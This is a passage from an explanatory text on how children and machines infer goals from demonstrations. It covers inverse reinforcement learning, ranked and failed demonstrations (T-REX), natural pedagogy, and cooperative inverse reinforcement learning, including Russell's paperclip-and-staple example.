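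The assumption fails where the two people differ, as it did for the toddlers with the trick cloth. People also want different things, so a child who uses her own way of planning to understand someone else shouldn't necessarily assume that they share her goals. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) reported that 14-month-olds who had watched an adult enjoy broccoli and recoil from crackers still offered her the crackers, which they preferred, whereas 18-month-olds tended to offer her the broccoli. The older children still had to interpret her smile and her disgust, perhaps by drawing on their own experience, but they didn't assume that she liked and disliked the same foods as they did.

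Machines can use the same shortcut. Roberta Raileanu and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to play games in which each had a hidden goal. An agent estimated its partner's goal by finding the goal that would have made its own policy act as the partner did. Agents that did this played better. But both agents in a pair had learned the same games by the same method, so they were about as alike as a learner and a demonstrator can be.

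The robot that inferred short programs from demonstrations also relied on being similar to the demonstrator. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) judged how sensible a person's behaviour was with the kind of planner the robot uses to act. That planner could only plan to pick things up, move them and put them down. If a demonstrator had pushed a mug across the table, the robot would have had no action of its own to compare it with. In the tests on a real robot, the demonstrator even steered the robot's own arm. The good results therefore support the method mainly where the robot and the person can do the same things.

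In other cases, a machine may be a poor model of a person. Like the child whose toys all had rubber grips, a robot that almost never slips would take the adult's slips as deliberate. A program that considers thousands of plans before each move, and never forgets one, would mistake absent-minded actions for purposeful ones. If such a machine assumes that people are "like me", it assumes they are nearly perfect planners, and of the standard models, that one makes the least allowance for mistakes. The robot could correct for differences it knows about, for example by simulating a weaker grip, but it would have to learn about them some other way.

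A model trained to copy people has an advantage here because it learns to predict their errors too. Zandonati and colleagues use a model of this kind, trained on text and images, but only to suggest goals, not to judge how people plan. Text is more informative than the behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because people write about their goals and mistakes, as in "I was trying to open it and my hand slipped". A learner still has to assume that people mostly mean what they write.

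### Watching the demonstrator in other settings

If the demonstrator is rational, seeing him in different circumstances can remove most of the ambiguity. With a smooth toy, a man whose reward is 1 for success behaves just like a man whose reward is −3 for success and 1 for failure. When both have rubber gloves, the first pulls and the second refuses.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) distinguished the ambiguity that new settings can remove from the ambiguity that they can't. Doubling all the rewards, or adding 1 to each, never changes what is best, so no experiment can detect it, but it also does no harm. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the rest disappears if the learner sees the best policy in enough environments to cover every way that actions could turn out. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch (2021) showed that far fewer can be enough. When rewards depend only on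 the state and the action, optimal behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ in the right way, can determine the reward up to a constant. (Their version of optimal behaviour includes a preference for varying one's actions, which makes choices more informative.)

These theorems assume that the learner knows exactly how each environment works and how the person behaves in it, and that the person wants the same thing throughout. A real demonstrator's priorities may change with the setting, as when someone is careful with glass and rough with plastic. The extra demonstrations that helped Zandonati and colleagues' robot could come from scenes with different layouts, which fits the theory, but extra demonstrations would also help by averaging out noise.

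Observing someone in varied settings isn't enough, in general, to separate their goals from how they plan. A man who slips only off smooth handles could be clumsy, or he could be a perfect planner whose goal is to slip off smooth handles but not rubber ones. Varied settings help once the learner makes some assumption about the planner. If it assumes that people have the same goal for smooth and rubber handles, it can use what the man does with rubber handles to tell whether he is clumsy or likes slipping.

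### Ranked and failed attempts

Someone can also tell the learner which demonstrations are better. Daniel Brown and colleagues (2019) developed a method called T-REX that learns from ranked demonstrations, none of which has to be good. It looks for a reward function that gives higher-ranked attempts a higher total. If two attempts have totals A and B, the model assumes that a person would prefer the first with probability

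exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)),

and adjusts the reward until the rankings are as probable as possible. The machine then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to pursue that reward.

In video games and simulated walking tasks, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration it had seen. A cloner would not be expected to do this, because it is trained only to copy. By comparing poor attempts with slightly better ones, T-REX could infer what made an attempt better and do more of it. This can fail because a pattern that holds among mediocre attempts need not hold among excellent ones. For example, if the better players in the sample just survived longer, the machine might learn to survive by hiding in a corner.

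Brown and colleagues also got good results without anyone ranking the demonstrations, by training T-REX on a learner's practice attempts and treating the later ones as better. That assumption is plausible for a child watching someone work at a puzzle. It would not help with the dumbbell, because the adult's third slip was no better than his first.

Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson (2016) used attempts labelled as successes or failures. Their method looks for a reward that makes the learner's behaviour resemble the successes and differ from the failures. In simulations and with data from a real robot, it learned faster and generalized better than a standard method that used only successes, especially when successes were few. With the dumbbell, pulling occurs in both successes and failures, so the learner could work out that the problem was the slip, not the pull.

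The toddlers in Meltzoff's experiment had no labels and saw no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones. In the "Whoops!" and "There!" experiment, those words served somewhat like labels, which may be why the children could choose what to copy.

Other methods have the machine judge the quality of demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe recent work that adjusts a demonstrator's influence during training according to how reliable the record seems. To judge reliability, the machine again needs some standard for a good demonstration.

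Rankings and labels add information that the demonstrations lack, because they come from someone who knows what the task is for. But ranking is also behaviour, so it depends on how the ranker chooses as well as on what she wants. She might prefer the attempt she saw last, or the one that looked more elegant. The formula assumes that her errors are random. If she consistently favours elegant attempts, the machine will learn to produce them.

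### Demonstrators who teach

The demonstrators discussed so far simply did the task while someone watched. A parent showing a child how to open a jar may instead look at the child first, then slow down and exaggerate the twist.

Csibra and Gergely's theory of *natural pedagogy* holds that human infants are born ready to learn from such displays. Signals such as eye contact, the infant's name, or the sing-song voice people use with babies lead infants to expect that the adult is about to show them something worth learning that will apply beyond the present occasion. In an experiment by Atsushi Senju and Csibra (2008), 6-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if she had first looked at them or spoken to them in that voice. The theory also fits the finding that infants copied the head touch selectively only when the adult had addressed them.

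If infants do expect to be taught, that expectation can also mislead them. Babies of about 10 months who have repeatedly found a toy in one box often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another. József Topál and colleagues (2008) found that babies made this mistake less often when the adult hid the toy without communicating with them. The researchers suggested that when the adult did communicate, the babies took the hiding game as a lesson about where toys belong.

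Critics think these signals work by attracting attention. Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014) had an adult look down and shiver, a striking movement that doesn't address anyone. Six-month-olds then followed her gaze, as they did after eye contact, but not after she had only looked down. Heyes (2016) reviewed the evidence for each part of the theory and concluded that children learn how to be taught, through general social tendencies and ordinary associative learning. The shivering experiment is a serious problem for the claim that infants follow gaze only when someone addresses them, but it doesn't show whether they draw broader conclusions from what an adult shows them than from what they happen to see her do.

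Teachers choose informative demonstrations. In "Showing versus doing" (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues had people move through a grid with coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Some people only tried to do well, while others knew that someone would learn from watching them. A person who is only heading for the goal has no reason to step on an orange tile that isn't on her way, so a watcher can't tell whether orange tiles take away points. People who were teaching tended to choose routes that showed which colours were safe.

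In Ho and colleagues' model, the probability that a teacher with reward R gives demonstration d is proportional to

P(R | d)^α,

where P(R | d) is how strongly a watcher would believe in R after seeing d, and α is how hard the teacher tries to be clear. Suppose that a direct route leaves the watcher 50% sure that orange is safe, and a detour across an orange tile makes her 95% sure. With α = 2, the detour is (0.95/0.5)² ≈ 3.6 times as likely as the direct route, so a teacher choosing between them takes it about 78% of the time. Even standard inverse reinforcement learning, which knows nothing about teaching, learned more from people who were showing than from people who were doing.

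But a teacher's detour is inefficient, and a learner who expects efficiency may misinterpret it, perhaps concluding that the teacher likes walking on orange. A child who watches an adult tap a box with a feather before opening it has the same difficulty. The tap is probably a quirk if the adult is just opening the box, but it is probably there for a reason if he is teaching. So over-imitation could be a sensible policy for a child who usually learns from people trying to teach her.

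### Making it a joint task

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. Both do better if the robot learns what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that her best strategy is often different from doing the task as well as she could alone, which is the behavior that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

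In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If Harriet ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than the 1.00 for one of each. The robot then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that infers from this that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. They do best if she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At the lower limit, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − 0.446) ≈ 51, the same as one of each followed by 50 of each.

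The robot can work this out only if it knows how Harriet chooses. The theory assumes that she plays her part in the game well and that the two of them have settled on the same way of interpreting her actions. If she made one of each out of habit, the robot would take it as a message. These assumptions make her planner more complicated but no easier to identify, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

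Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer for a robot to mistake someone just doing a task for a teacher, or the reverse. They proved that in games where the person and the robot share a reward, it is safer to interpret the person literally, as someone just doing the task. Their experiments with data from people supported this, and showed that a robot designed to interpret people as teachers is sensitive to errors in its model of the person. Such a robot can mistake any accidental detour for a hint. A robot that interprets a teacher literally misses some of her hints but still learns from what she does.
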